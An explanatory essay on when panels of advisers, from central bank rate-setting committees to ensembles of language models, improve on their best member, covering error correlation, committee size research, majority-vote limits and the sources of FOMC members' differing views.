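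Disagreement signals an error by the first adviser only if the second answers correctly. In this example, the second adviser exposes 90% of the first one's errors under independence, 67% at ρ = 0.26 and 58% at ρ = 0.36. A checker from another family is therefore better if it is equally accurate. If it errs 15% of the time instead of 10%, both advisers are wrong in 4.3% of cases, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

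With three or more advisers, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often the majority errs. For example, if three advisers each err 10% of the time and every pair errs together in 3% of cases, ρ is 0.22. If all three err whenever two do, the majority is wrong 3% of the time. If the third adviser is always right when two err, the majority is wrong 9% of the time, 3% for each of the three pairs. The first panel is wrong less often, but nobody dissents from its wrong decisions, while the second has a correct dissenter every time it is wrong.

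This is why Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn against using the effective number to predict the accuracy of a majority vote. One panel of three top models had an effective number of only 1.4, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. An eleven-model panel that included weaker models had a higher effective number, 3.8, but its majority was right less often, 91.5% of the time.

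### Accuracy and diversity

Accuracy and difference can pull in opposite directions, and for numerical forecasts there is an exact account of the trade-off. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1995 for ensembles of neural networks. Scott Page, a social scientist, later popularised it as the "diversity prediction theorem":

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

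Diversity here means the average squared difference between the members' forecasts and the group's average. To prove the formula, we split each member's error into two parts, the member's difference from the group average and the group average's difference from the truth. We then square each error and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from the group average add up to zero.

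Suppose the right rate is 4%, and three advisers recommend 3.8%, 4.1% and 4.4%. In basis points, their errors are −20, +10 and +40, so the average squared error is 700. Their mean recommendation is 4.1%, and their distances from it are −30, 0 and +30, so diversity, the average squared distance, is 600. The group's squared error is 700 − 600 = 100, so its mean recommendation is off by 10 basis points.

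If an adviser who recommends 5% replaces the third adviser, diversity rises from 600 to 2,600. But the average individual squared error rises more, from 700 to 3,500, and the group misses by 30 basis points. If the original three instead gain a fourth adviser who recommends 3.6%, the group misses by only 2.5 basis points. The fourth adviser misses by 40 basis points, as much as the worst of the original three, but in the direction that offsets their net error.

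The formula implies that a group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, though it can still be larger than the best member's. The formula doesn't show how to build a better group, because its terms can be calculated only once the truth is known, and nobody can increase diversity without changing individual errors.

A second adviser can help even if it is less accurate than the first, but the more correlated their errors are, the closer it must come to the first adviser's accuracy. Suppose the first adviser typically misses by 30 basis points, and the central bank takes a simple average of the two. If their errors are independent, the average beats the first adviser alone as long as the second typically misses by less than 52 basis points. That limit falls to 46 at a correlation of 0.2 and to 34 at 0.77. A weighted average can relax the limit by giving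 the weaker adviser less weight, but somebody then has to know the right weights.

Adding weaker advisers can also make a majority vote less accurate. If two independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. Correlation can make a weaker model the better choice. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar 1978 finding by Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding those with the best individual records.

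### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a group of randomly chosen problem-solvers can beat a group of the best ones. In their computer experiment, solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, which it tries in turn, moving whenever a step leads to a higher number. When none does, the next solver takes over from the same spot. The best individual solvers tended to resemble one another and get stuck in the same places, so random groups usually reached slightly higher numbers.

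Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, and it became a popular argument for diverse teams. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is close to trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that wherever one gets stuck, some other kind of solver can make progress. They make the random group large enough that it almost certainly contains every kind of solver it needs to find the best solution every time. The pool is also so large that copies of the single best solver fill the entire "best" group. The theorem therefore compares a group that is almost certain to succeed with what is in effect one solver, which sometimes gets stuck.

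Thompson is right that the theorem is no evidence that variety beats skill in general. The experiment is also a poor model of rate-setting because its solvers know at once when they have found a higher number, so a group can try any member's suggestion and keep it only if it works. A monetary policy committee cannot do that, because the results of its decisions come too late. The weakness of a group of copies does carry over, since twelve personas running on the best available model are a lot like Hong and Page's group of identical experts.

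### Why measured correlations can mislead

All these formulas need a value for ρ, and the usual way of measuring it can exaggerate how strongly forecasters' misjudgments are correlated. Spiro asked models for the probabilities of events and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If an event has a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who says 50% gets an error of −0.5 if it happens and +0.5 if it does not. Every other perfect forecaster gets the same error, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although none of them misjudged the probability.

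Imperfect forecasters have the same problem. Suppose two of them typically misjudge such events by 15 percentage points, independently of each other. Each forecaster's error is then the sum of a shared part, with variance 0.25, and a private part, with variance 0.15² = 0.0225. The measured correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.2725, or about 0.92.

Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the unpredictability of events contributes to the correlation between the models' errors. The models' average squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the crowd of forecasters on the website Metaculus scored 0.084 on the same questions. The crowd's error also includes this unpredictability, which can therefore account for at most about 0.084, or about half of the models' error. If the rest of the models' errors had been unrelated, their correlation would have been about 0.5 at most.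 The measured correlation of 0.77 is therefore evidence of shared misjudgment, but of much less than one would infer from 0.77 alone. Some of the remaining correlation may also come from news that the crowd had and the models lacked.

The cause of the correlation makes no difference to the accuracy of the panel's final forecast, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the advisers share, even if it comes from bad luck. The cause matters a great deal when comparing models with people, because a human committee faces the same bad luck.

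Questions with known answers avoid the problem of luck, but some are harder for everyone, which also makes errors correlate. Kohli tested for this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, with difficulty judged by how much 100 people disagreed about the answer. Shared difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.06, compared with the 0.39 Kohli measured.

Correlations between judgments are a different quantity from correlations between errors. Broomell and Budescu cite 0.60 for managers forecasting a magazine's advertising pages and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Experts who track the truth closely will agree closely even if their remaining errors are unrelated, so these figures do not belong in the formula for the effective number. Comparing them with Spiro's 0.77 also cannot show whether people's or models' errors are more correlated, because that would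 require people and models to forecast the same events, with errors defined in the same way.

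## How many members a panel needs

Central bank committees are mostly similar in size. Blinder (2007), in *On the Design of Monetary Policy Committees*, compiled surveys in which about half of central banks had committees of seven to nine members. The Swiss National Bank had three members, and the Federal Reserve had 19 participants, including non-voters. Someone building an ensemble has no such custom to follow and can query fifty models almost as easily as five. The formula for the effective number of advisers implies that each extra member adds less than the one before. But it assumes that group size doesn't affect how members behave, which may not be true of people.

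### Committee size and inflation

Berger and Nitsch (2010), in *Too Many Cooks?*, looked for the best size in the historical record. They identified the members of the monetary policy committees at 33 central banks between 1960 and 2006, and estimated an equation of this form:

inflation next year = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size² + country effect + year effect + error.

The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, and the year effect absorbs shocks common to all of them, such as a jump in oil prices. The estimates therefore depend on whether a country's inflation moved after its committee changed size. The squared term lets inflation fall with committee size at first and rise later. If β₁ is negative and β₂ positive, the curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at −β₁/(2β₂) members.

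The study found a U-shaped relationship between committee size and inflation. At the sample's average inflation rate of 8%, having five decision-makers instead of one was associated with inflation about two percentage points lower. That benefit disappeared as committees approached ten members. Inflation was also steadiest with committees of intermediate size.

With country effects included, the lowest point was at five members. When Berger and Nitsch dropped those effects and compared countries with one another, adjusting for income, trade and central bank independence, it moved to nine. They therefore give the answer as "about five to nine". An earlier draft, *Too many Cooks?* (2008), used data up to 2000 and gave a range of seven to ten.

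The difference between five and nine members matters a lot, because the fitted curve is a parabola, which is symmetric around its lowest point. If inflation is lowest at five members, a committee of nine does about as well as a lone governor, whereas if it is lowest at nine, a committee does that badly only when it reaches 17 members. The Bank of England's nine-member MPC is therefore either the ideal size or hardly better than one person, depending on the estimate. The comparison with one person is uncertain, because few central banks in the sample had a single decision-maker.

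The effect of committee size is also hard to isolate, because governments choose the size and often change other things at the same time, as Britain did in 1997. Berger and Nitsch added a measure of central bank independence to the version with country effects, but this cut the sample by about half and weakened the result somewhat. That version also depends on the few countries whose committees changed size. Brazil's changed most, from as many as 26 members to nine in the late 1980s, when the country had some of the highest inflation in the world.

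Inflation might even determine the size of the committee. To guard against this, Berger and Nitsch related size to the following year's inflation and, in a further test, used older values of the variables to predict their changes. The U-shape held in both tests, but neither can separate the effect of a new committee from the effects of other reforms made at the same time. Unstable economies also tend to have larger committees, according to *Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Size* (2007), which Blinder cites, so large committees may look worse than they are.

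Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz (2010), in *Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility*, instead measured success by how far inflation strayed from its own trend in 75 countries between 2000 and 2005. It strayed more in countries whose committees had fewer than five members. They estimated that if inflation typically strays by 1 percentage point under a committee of five, it would stray by about 1.9 points under a smaller one. They found no further improvement above five members, and no clear deterioration even beyond nine.

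The estimate for small committees is only borderline significant, and according to Berger and Nitsch just eight of the 75 countries had a small committee. Most of the eight were small countries, but Erhart and colleagues found that population could not explain volatility in place of committee size. With only eight cases, though, a few unusual countries could still produce the result.

The benchmark of five comes from the economist Anne Sibert. In *Central Banking by Committee* (2006), she reviewed research on small groups, much of it from social psychology, and concluded that the ideal committee may not have many more than five members. The historical evidence is compatible with her conclusion, but it is better evidence against very small committees than against committees of nine.

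### Four students against eight

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of cause because the experimenter sets the group size. In their Berkeley experiment, Blinder and Morgan had 21 groups of four and 21 groups of eight play the interest-rate game. The larger groups scored 2.3 points more out of 100, partly because they happened to contain better players. Adjusting for members' average solo scores reduced the advantage to 1.3 points (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time). A group of eight is also more likely to include one excellent player, and adjusting for the best member's score brought the advantage down to 1.0 point (p = 0.12).

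Larger groups did not react faster to the shock or choose the right direction more often, but they made 0.27 fewer rate changes per game, out of about 2.25. Each change deducts half a point, so making fewer changes directly accounts for only about 0.13 points, a tenth of the larger groups' advantage. The rest presumably comes from choosing better rates.

Blinder and Morgan suggest several reasons why the gain was so small. The best size might be six, with four and eight about equally far from it. Four and eight might also be too close to show much difference. And every member did the same job, whereas members of a real committee can specialise.

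But the formulas predict a small gain even if nobody slacks and every discussion goes well. Suppose each member typically misses the right rate by 30 basis points and the error correlation is 0.2. The average of four members then misses by 19 basis points and the average of eight by 16, so most of the benefit comes from the first four members.

### Why larger groups of people can get worse

Diminishing returns explain why a tenth member adds little, but a tenth member would do harm only if members behaved differently in a larger group.

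Members of larger committees may do less work. Gai (2023), in *The Governance of Monetary Policy*, a background report for a review of Australia's central bank, describes information about the economy as a public good: one member gathers it and all of them use it. As a committee grows, any one member's effort is less likely to change the decision. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, a member of a committee of five casts the deciding vote 37.5% of the time. With nine members it is 27%, and with 19 it is 19%. It is also harder to notice a member who does little work when the committee is large. Gai cites a finding from Sibert's review that people who expect to work alone remember more of what they read than people who expect to work in a group.

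Blinder thinks free-riding on a rate-setting committee "strains credulity". He says that for most members the job is the most important of their career, and that on the FOMC he saw them prepare carefully to sway their colleagues, or at least to sound smart. Gai replies that many members go on to more successful and interesting roles elsewhere. Neither offers data on how hard members work. The usual remedy for free-riding is easy to apply. Sibert recommends publishing each member's vote, as the Bank of England does, and Maier, in *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, also wants committees to make individual performance identifiable.

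Coordination also gets harder in larger committees. Members sound each other out in pairs before a meeting, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of members. Five members form ten pairs, nine form 36 and 19 form 171.

Larger groups also talk differently. Erhart and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which groups of five interrupted each other and talked back and forth, while groups of ten mostly listened to a dominant speaker. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in 2007 that with more than nine members "some people have more say than others" and an inner circle might form. A committee of 19 in which four people do the talking is at most as independent as a committee of four, but it costs more to run.

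### Which limits apply to software

If a program queries nine language models separately, each one works as it would alone, so the models do not free-ride on one another. The staff who use their forecasts still could, though. An economist who would check one model's forecast line by line may only skim nine forecasts that agree.

Coordinating the models takes almost no computation if a program simply counts their votes or takes a median, and because the models don't confer, none can dominate the others. Coordination takes significant computation if the models read each other's answers, since nine models would have 72 answers to read between them in every round and 19 would have 342.

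So the reasons for stopping at five or nine people mostly do not apply to an AI ensemble. Another AI adviser is easy to add but may contribute almost nothing, especially if it is the same model asked again. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number, any number of repeated answers from one model is worth at most 1.25 independent answers, and any number of answers from different models is worth at most 2.4.

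Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer can even reduce accuracy. If a model answers a hard yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 35% of the time and the majority of nine only 27%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this result for small models, where majority voting "hurts the majority" of hard science problems.

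### What each added model contributes

Kohli's study of nine judges from seven model families shows most clearly what happens as a panel grows. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent judges for every possible panel of each size. On average, two judges were equivalent to 1.45 independent ones, three to 1.69, five to 1.96 and all nine to 2.18. The last four judges added 0.22 of an independent judge, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 2.6 for an unlimited number of similar judges.

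The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the questions. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best judge alone, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, so the other eight added only 0.2 points. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Dropping any one of six particular judges would have made the panel slightly more accurate. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped, and the best of the stable weighting methods closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

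Groups of ten people did better by this measure, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. Kohli also drew each group's answers at random from those 100, so the answers were related only through the difficulty of the question, whereas members of a real committee have read the same briefing.

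The most useful addition to a panel may not be the next-best model. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tested nine recent models on the same puzzles. Across the 193 puzzles compared, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. The best partner for GPT-6.1 was an older model, Opus 4.8, which solved 18 of the puzzles GPT-6.1 had failed, while Opus 5.5 solved 12. Adding Opus 5.5 to a panel that already had GPT-6.1 and three other models increased the number of puzzles solved by only one.

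Every model failed the same 17 of the 193 puzzles, and a panel that has to adopt one of its members' answers can't get such questions right. Chen calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong β. A vote, or any rule for choosing which model to trust, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, every model missed the same 17, so β was 5.2%. The best single model solved 83.6%, so such a panel could gain at most 11.2 percentage points.

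More members do little to raise this ceiling. Chen illustrates why with a simple model in which a share π of questions defeats everyone, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α₀. Then *m* models are all wrong with probability

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

If π is 5% and α₀ is 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and five on 5.03%. Adding more models can lower this rate by at most another 0.03 percentage points, because it cannot fall below π. Correlations between pairs of models do not reveal this floor. For the 67 models, the joint failure rate estimated from these correlations was 2.1% of the problems, less than half the true figure.

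The ceiling applies to votes, and to the median of an odd number of forecasts, but not to averages. An average can be closer to the truth than any of the numbers in it, as with the four rate recommendations in the previous section. This is an argument for asking models for a number instead of a yes or no when choosing an interest rate.

### Why a majority loses to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

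Majority voting went wrong for two reasons. First, every model had one vote, however good it was. Four models scored above 85%, but the weakest two scored below 60%, and the strong models were easily outnumbered. Second, when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been spread over all three wrong options, a minority of models with the right answer could often still have won the vote.

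The 98.4% figure makes the loss look more avoidable than it was. With four options and fifteen models, at least one model will often be right by luck. Chen tested how much the format matters by giving models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from practically none with options to ten without them. A panel choosing an interest rate has even fewer options. If some members vote to hold and others to raise by 25 basis points, one side will be right if either choice is correct, but the central bank still has to work out which.

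Predicting which model will get a given question right is difficult even when there are answers to learn from. Chen trained several programs to do this, and none did reliably better than always using the best model. Chen also gave the task to a language model, along with a summary of each model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

### When a majority wins

When three advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, the two weaker ones change the outcome only if they both disagree with the best one. The majority is therefore more accurate than its best member if and only if being outvoted corrects that member's mistakes more often than it overturns that member's right answers.

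If errors are independent, the best adviser is right with probability *p* and the other two with probability *q*, this means

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)², or q/(1 − q) > √(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose three advisers make independent errors and decide by majority vote. If one is right 90% of the time, the panel does better than that adviser alone only if the other two, when equally accurate, are each right more than 75% of the time. That threshold is odds of 3 to 1, the square root of the best adviser's 9 to 1. The panel is right 92.8% of the time if the other two are each 80% accurate, but only 86.8% if they are each 70% accurate.

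Most mixtures of models fail this test. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority with its best member. On average, the majority scored 2 points lower on easier questions and 10 points lower on harder ones. Mixtures of models of similar quality did better. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared combinations of three different models with three answers from the best one. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

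A panel of similarly accurate members gains little from majority voting if their errors overlap too much. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, each with about 82% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, and the majority vote was right 82.9% of the time.

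Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative. Manrique and colleagues conclude from their results that it "does not help", but the majority beat all but the top four of their 15 models. The average model got 74.6% right, nearly 10 points less than the majority. Someone who knows which model is best should use that model. In Colombian law the best model was fairly easy to identify, because the questions had an answer key and the ranking was much the same in every area of law.

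A central bank has no set of correct interest rates against which to grade models. It could rank them on something it can check sooner, such as forecasts of next quarter's inflation, but a model that forecasts inflation well may still give bad advice on how to respond to it. Without a trustworthy ranking, taking the median recommendation of three to five models that do about equally well on such tests is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. Going from five models to nine would cost little, but in Kohli's test five already had 90% of the independence of nine.

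## How human committee members differ

Another member improves a committee only by making different errors from the members it already has. People on a rate-setting committee can differ in four ways:

- They may have different goals. One minds inflation more than unemployment, and another the reverse.
- They may have different information. One has heard from exporters that orders are falling, and the others have not.
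- They may differ in skill, so that one forecasts better than another from the same figures. (A spread of skill made no difference to Blinder and Morgan's student groups.)
- They may hold different beliefs about how the economy works. One thinks that a higher interest rate mainly slows price rises, and another that it mainly costs jobs.

Only some of these differences help a committee correct errors. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that raising the rate by 50 basis points would lower inflation by 0.2 percentage points and eliminate 100,000 jobs. Anna thinks the lower inflation is worth the lost jobs, and Ben does not. Neither has made a mistake, and no later data could resolve their disagreement. If they agree on 25 basis points, they have compromised between their preferences rather than corrected an error.

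Carla and David both want inflation at 2% and as many jobs as that allows. Unemployment is 4%. Carla believes that inflation picks up once unemployment falls below 4.5%, so she wants to raise the interest rate. David puts the threshold at 3.5%, so he wants to wait. If the true threshold is 4.1%, Carla's estimate is 0.4 points too high and David's is 0.6 points too low, but their average is only 0.1 points too low.

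The formulas for averaging errors assume that there is one right rate. That is true for Carla and David, but Anna and Ben each have a different right rate. This is why Kocher's case for diverse committees requires the members to share a goal.

### When different goals lead to different votes

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2008), in *Preference Heterogeneity in Monetary Policy Committees*, worked out when members with different goals will disagree. In their model, each member wants to keep this sum as small as possible:

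(π − π*)² + α(x − x*)²

Here π is inflation, π* is its target, x is output, x* is the level of output the economy can sustain, and α is the weight the member puts on output. Each point of excess output raises inflation by λ, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers output by φ. The member's preferred rate then rises by ε/φ after a demand shock of size ε, and by λη/(φ(α + λ²)) after a supply shock of size η.

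The weight α appears only in the second expression. A demand shock, such as a spending boom, pushes output and inflation up together, so raising the interest rate counters both. A supply shock, such as a jump in energy prices, raises inflation without raising output, so bringing inflation down means reducing output. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, a supply shock of one point makes a member with α = 0.25 want a rate one point higher, while a member with α = 1 wants it only 0.4 points higher.

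Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested the model on 901 votes by 18 members of the Bank of England's MPC between 1997 and 2006, when about two thirds of decisions were not unanimous. They estimated how strongly each member's preferred interest rate responded to expected inflation and unemployment. Roughly as the model predicts, members clearly differed in their response to inflation (p = 0.003), but the evidence that they differed in their response to unemployment was weaker (p = 0.053).

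But λ is in the second expression too. If two members have the same goals but disagree about how strongly output affects inflation, they will also agree about demand shocks and split over supply shocks, so an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell Anna and Ben from Carla and David.

### What the transcripts show

Verbatim transcripts can show why committee members differ, because members give their reasons. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts of 268 FOMC meetings from 1966 to 1990 and recorded the rate each participant wanted and why. On average, 18% of participants ended the discussion wanting a rate at least 25 basis points away from the one the committee chose, and about 10% wanted a rate at least 50 basis points away.

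Goals explained little of this. The press calls members who give priority to fighting inflation "hawks" and those who care more about jobs and growth "doves", but the two groups responded almost identically to the staff's inflation forecast. When it rose by one point, hawks eventually wanted an interest rate 1.69 points higher and doves wanted one 1.60 points higher.

Members differed more in what they thought a rate change would do. Howes and colleagues scored members' statements from 1, for the view that monetary policy affects almost only output, to 5, for the view that it affects almost only prices. The average was 3.2, and doves consistently saw larger effects on output than hawks did. These beliefs can change. In December 1968 the president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, Darryl Francis, cited a staff study in which slower money growth cut inflation from 4% to 2.5% and reduced economic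 growth by only half a point. By February 1970 he was citing new research in which faster money growth raised output and barely affected inflation.

This evidence is limited because members expressed a view on the trade-off in only about one in eight of the speaker records. Also, a member who hates inflation has a motive to argue that fighting it does little economic harm, so a difference in goals can look like a difference in beliefs.

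Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025), in *Policy by Committee*, used a language model to sort the arguments from 365 FOMC meetings between 1976 and 2019, and checked its work against human coders. They looked at what each member believed about the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. If the curve is steep, low unemployment raises inflation a lot and high unemployment lowers it a lot. Members who thought it was steep forecast higher inflation than their colleagues when unemployment was low, and lower inflation when unemployment was high. Merely disliking inflation, or always expecting it, would not explain this reversal.

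Of the committee members' arguments that cited data, 82% cited public data. Leaving out the arguments based on private information hardly changed members' positions (the correlation with their original positions was 0.93 or more). About 78% of the variation in positions came from members interpreting the same topics differently, and only 19% from their choosing different topics.

In July 2019, for example, FOMC members interpreted the same low inflation differently. Esther George, John Williams and Mary Daly had all forecast the economy well that year, and all three saw that inflation was low. George concluded that inflation had stopped responding much to unemployment, and dissented from the committee's decision to cut its rate by 25 basis points. Williams and Daly supported the cut because they concluded that the economy could sustain lower unemployment than they had thought, and that policy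 was therefore too tight.

As in the laboratory, members differed mainly in how they interpreted the same data. AI models could differ in this way only if they held different beliefs about the economy, and people seem to get such beliefs partly from something that models lack.

### Where the beliefs come from

Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, traced FOMC members' views to the inflation they had lived through. They collected 7,350 votes from 659 meetings between 1951 and 2014. For each member, they calculated an inflation forecast based on the inflation rates of that member's lifetime, with more weight on recent years. They compared members at the same meeting, so that the state of the economy could not explain the differences.

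These forecasts typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, but that gap was associated with a marked difference in votes. A member whose forecast was 0.1 points higher was 1.2 percentage points more likely to dissent in favour of a higher rate, compared with an average of 4%. The same member was about 0.8 points less likely to dissent in favour of a lower rate, compared with an average of 2.4%. The most extreme case was Henry Wallich, who grew up in Germany during the hyperinflation of the early 1920s and served on the Federal Reserve Board from 1974 to 1986. Malmendier and colleagues count 26 dissents by Wallich, 24 of them for tighter policy.

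Education may also matter. Bordo and Istrefi (2018), in *Perceived FOMC*, studied 130 members who served between 1960 and 2015. A classification based on some 20,000 newspaper articles and reports labels 39% of them hawks, 30% doves and 24% "swingers", who changed sides. Most members with doctorates from Chicago and like-minded departments were hawks. Those from Harvard, MIT, Yale or Berkeley, where Keynesian ideas were stronger, were more evenly split but leaned towards being doves or swingers. In a 1985 survey that Bordo and Istrefi cite, every Chicago graduate student agreed that inflation is primarily a monetary phenomenon, while 46% of those at Harvard disagreed.

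Hawks were also rarer among members born during the Great Depression than among those born before it, although the Depression group has only 17 members. Bordo and Istrefi point out that students may choose a university that suits the views they already have. Journalists also relied partly on members' backgrounds when they called them hawks or doves, so some of the link between background and label comes from the labelling itself. Votes do not have this labelling problem, and Chicago-type graduates were also more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy.

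The pattern extends beyond the United States. Madeira (2026), in *How does life experience of central bank leaders affect monetary policy*, collected biographies of more than 3,000 governors, deputies and board members from over 200 countries. A country's interest rate was about 30 basis points higher if the inflation its governor had lived through since age 18 implied a forecast one percentage point higher, after adjustment for recent inflation, growth and the previous rate. The effect was smaller in advanced economies. According to the underlying working paper, *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions* (2025), it was also smaller for governors who had worked in a finance ministry. However, the country's firms and workers lived through the same inflation as the governor, so part of the effect may come from their expectations.

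These studies also show how much committee members have in common. FOMC members' lifetime forecasts are usually close together because most members are of similar age and grew up in the same country. Central bank leaders' training has also become more alike. Madeira finds that the share with a doctorate rose from around 20% in the early 1970s to 40% or more, and that in the Americas the share who earned a doctorate abroad, in the US or UK, peaked at about 45%.

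Language models lack even this source of variety, because they have not lived through any inflation.

### How a dominant chair narrows the range of views

Members' differences can improve a decision only if they affect it. Howes and colleagues measured how closely the FOMC's decisions followed each participant's wishes. When the chair wanted a change one point larger, the actual change was more than 0.8 points larger. The figure was about half that for the other governors and lower still for the regional presidents, whether or not they had a vote.

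To see how much accuracy this could lose, suppose that twelve members each typically miss the right rate by 30 basis points, with an error correlation of 0.2. If all twelve count equally, their average typically misses by 15 basis points, which makes them equivalent to 3.75 independent advisers. If the chair has 80% of the weight and the other eleven share the rest, the typical miss rises to 25 basis points, only slightly better than the chair's own 30, and the effective number of advisers falls to 1.4.

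The 0.8 that Howes and colleagues estimated is not literally a weight, because a chair who finds out what the other members will accept and then proposes it will also seem to get his or her way. The other members' views would then reach the decision through the chair. The transcripts cannot rule this out, because much of the persuasion happens before the meeting.

There is some evidence that dissenting openly reduces a member's influence. A member's preferences had almost 20% less influence for each dissent in the previous four meetings. Howes and colleagues suggest that this may be a punishment, or that members dissent when they can already see they are losing the argument.

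A chair does not have to be this powerful. The Governor of the Bank of England has one of nine votes, and the leaders in Blinder and Morgan's experiment had little real power. In an AI ensemble, the designer decides how much power to give any one model. If one model reads the answers of eight others and writes the final recommendation, its errors can dominate in the same way.

### Do the differences improve policy?

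That committee members differ is well established. Whether their differences make policy better is another matter, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

The best evidence in favour comes from Laarits and colleagues, who found that the FOMC listens more to members who have recently been right. They compared members' forecasts with the data released before the next meeting. Members whose forecasts had been one standard deviation more accurate were 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to dissent, compared with an average dissent rate of 6.9%. The committee's decisions were also closer to what those members had argued for. So the FOMC does more than average its members' views, and it seems to have a way of identifying whose beliefs fit the facts.

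Laarits and colleagues also show mathematically that a mixture of two members' beliefs can beat even the better member's. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be low, on target or high. One member puts the chances at 23%, 33% and 43%, and another at 43%, 33% and 23%. Both are wrong, but their average is exactly right. For a mixture to beat both members, each has to be better than the other at explaining some part of what can happen.

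But following whoever was right last time is risky, because a good forecast may have been luck. In the model, members who care only about fitting the latest data overreact to every new figure, while completely stubborn members always settle on an equal mixture. A little stubbornness helps when the data are noisy. If the ideal weight on one member's beliefs is 60%, equal weights are off by 10 percentage points. Some stubbornness then improves the result if fitting only the latest data would give the weight a standard deviation of more than 10 points. The same applies to a central bank that weights AI models by the accuracy of their latest forecasts.

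None of this shows that the FOMC made better decisions as a result, because Laarits and colleagues measured who had influence, not how well policy turned out.

Defenders of diversity have the most trouble explaining the evidence on forecasts. Before each meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff give every member of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) the same forecast. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that members put a weight of at least about 37% on their own lifetime experience when they forecast inflation. They also cite a 2008 study by Christina and David Romer, which found that FOMC members' departures from the staff forecast made it less accurate. The Romers looked at the middle of the range of members' forecasts, so individual errors could already cancel. Members shared the error that remained, plausibly because they had lived through much the same inflation.

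That shared experience also seems to have affected policy. By a rough calculation in the same study, the interest rate in the 2000s would often have been 50 to 100 basis points lower if members had relied on the staff forecast alone. Economists still dispute what the right rate was, so it is unclear whether a lower one would have been better. Comparing committees has not settled the question either, since Berger and Nitsch found only weak evidence that a committee's composition matters.

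In *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views* (Lacker, 2024), Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Reserve Bank, argues that views at the Federal Reserve had narrowed by 2021, and that this may have contributed to its slow response when inflation rose sharply. Dissents fell from 0.73 per meeting under Ben Bernanke and 0.70 under Janet Yellen to 0.31 under Jerome Powell. Lacker offers two conjectures about the cause. The first is that the Board in Washington began to join the search for regional presidents at an early stage and steered it towards people who shared its views. In 2009 just over half of the presidents had published several academic papers on monetary policy or macroeconomics, but the regional banks have appointed nobody new with that background since 2011. The second conjecture is that members came under more pressure to keep disagreements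 private.

If Lacker is right, the committee lost the third kind of robustness, noticing errors in time. Economists outside the Federal Reserve disagreed widely in 2021, so a more varied committee would probably have included someone who argued for raising rates earlier. However, the fall in dissents is only weak evidence that members disagreed less, because the transcripts show that they often disagreed without dissenting. A committee with an early critic might also still have followed its chair.

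In *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), a summary of their research, Howes and colleagues note that as Powell's term neared its end, members disagreed in public more than at almost any time in recent decades. They suggest that a departing chair has less power to discourage dissent.

The Bank of England's committee has four outside members and a long record of split votes, which is much of what Lacker wants for the Federal Reserve. It still began raising its rate only three months before the FOMC did, in December 2021.

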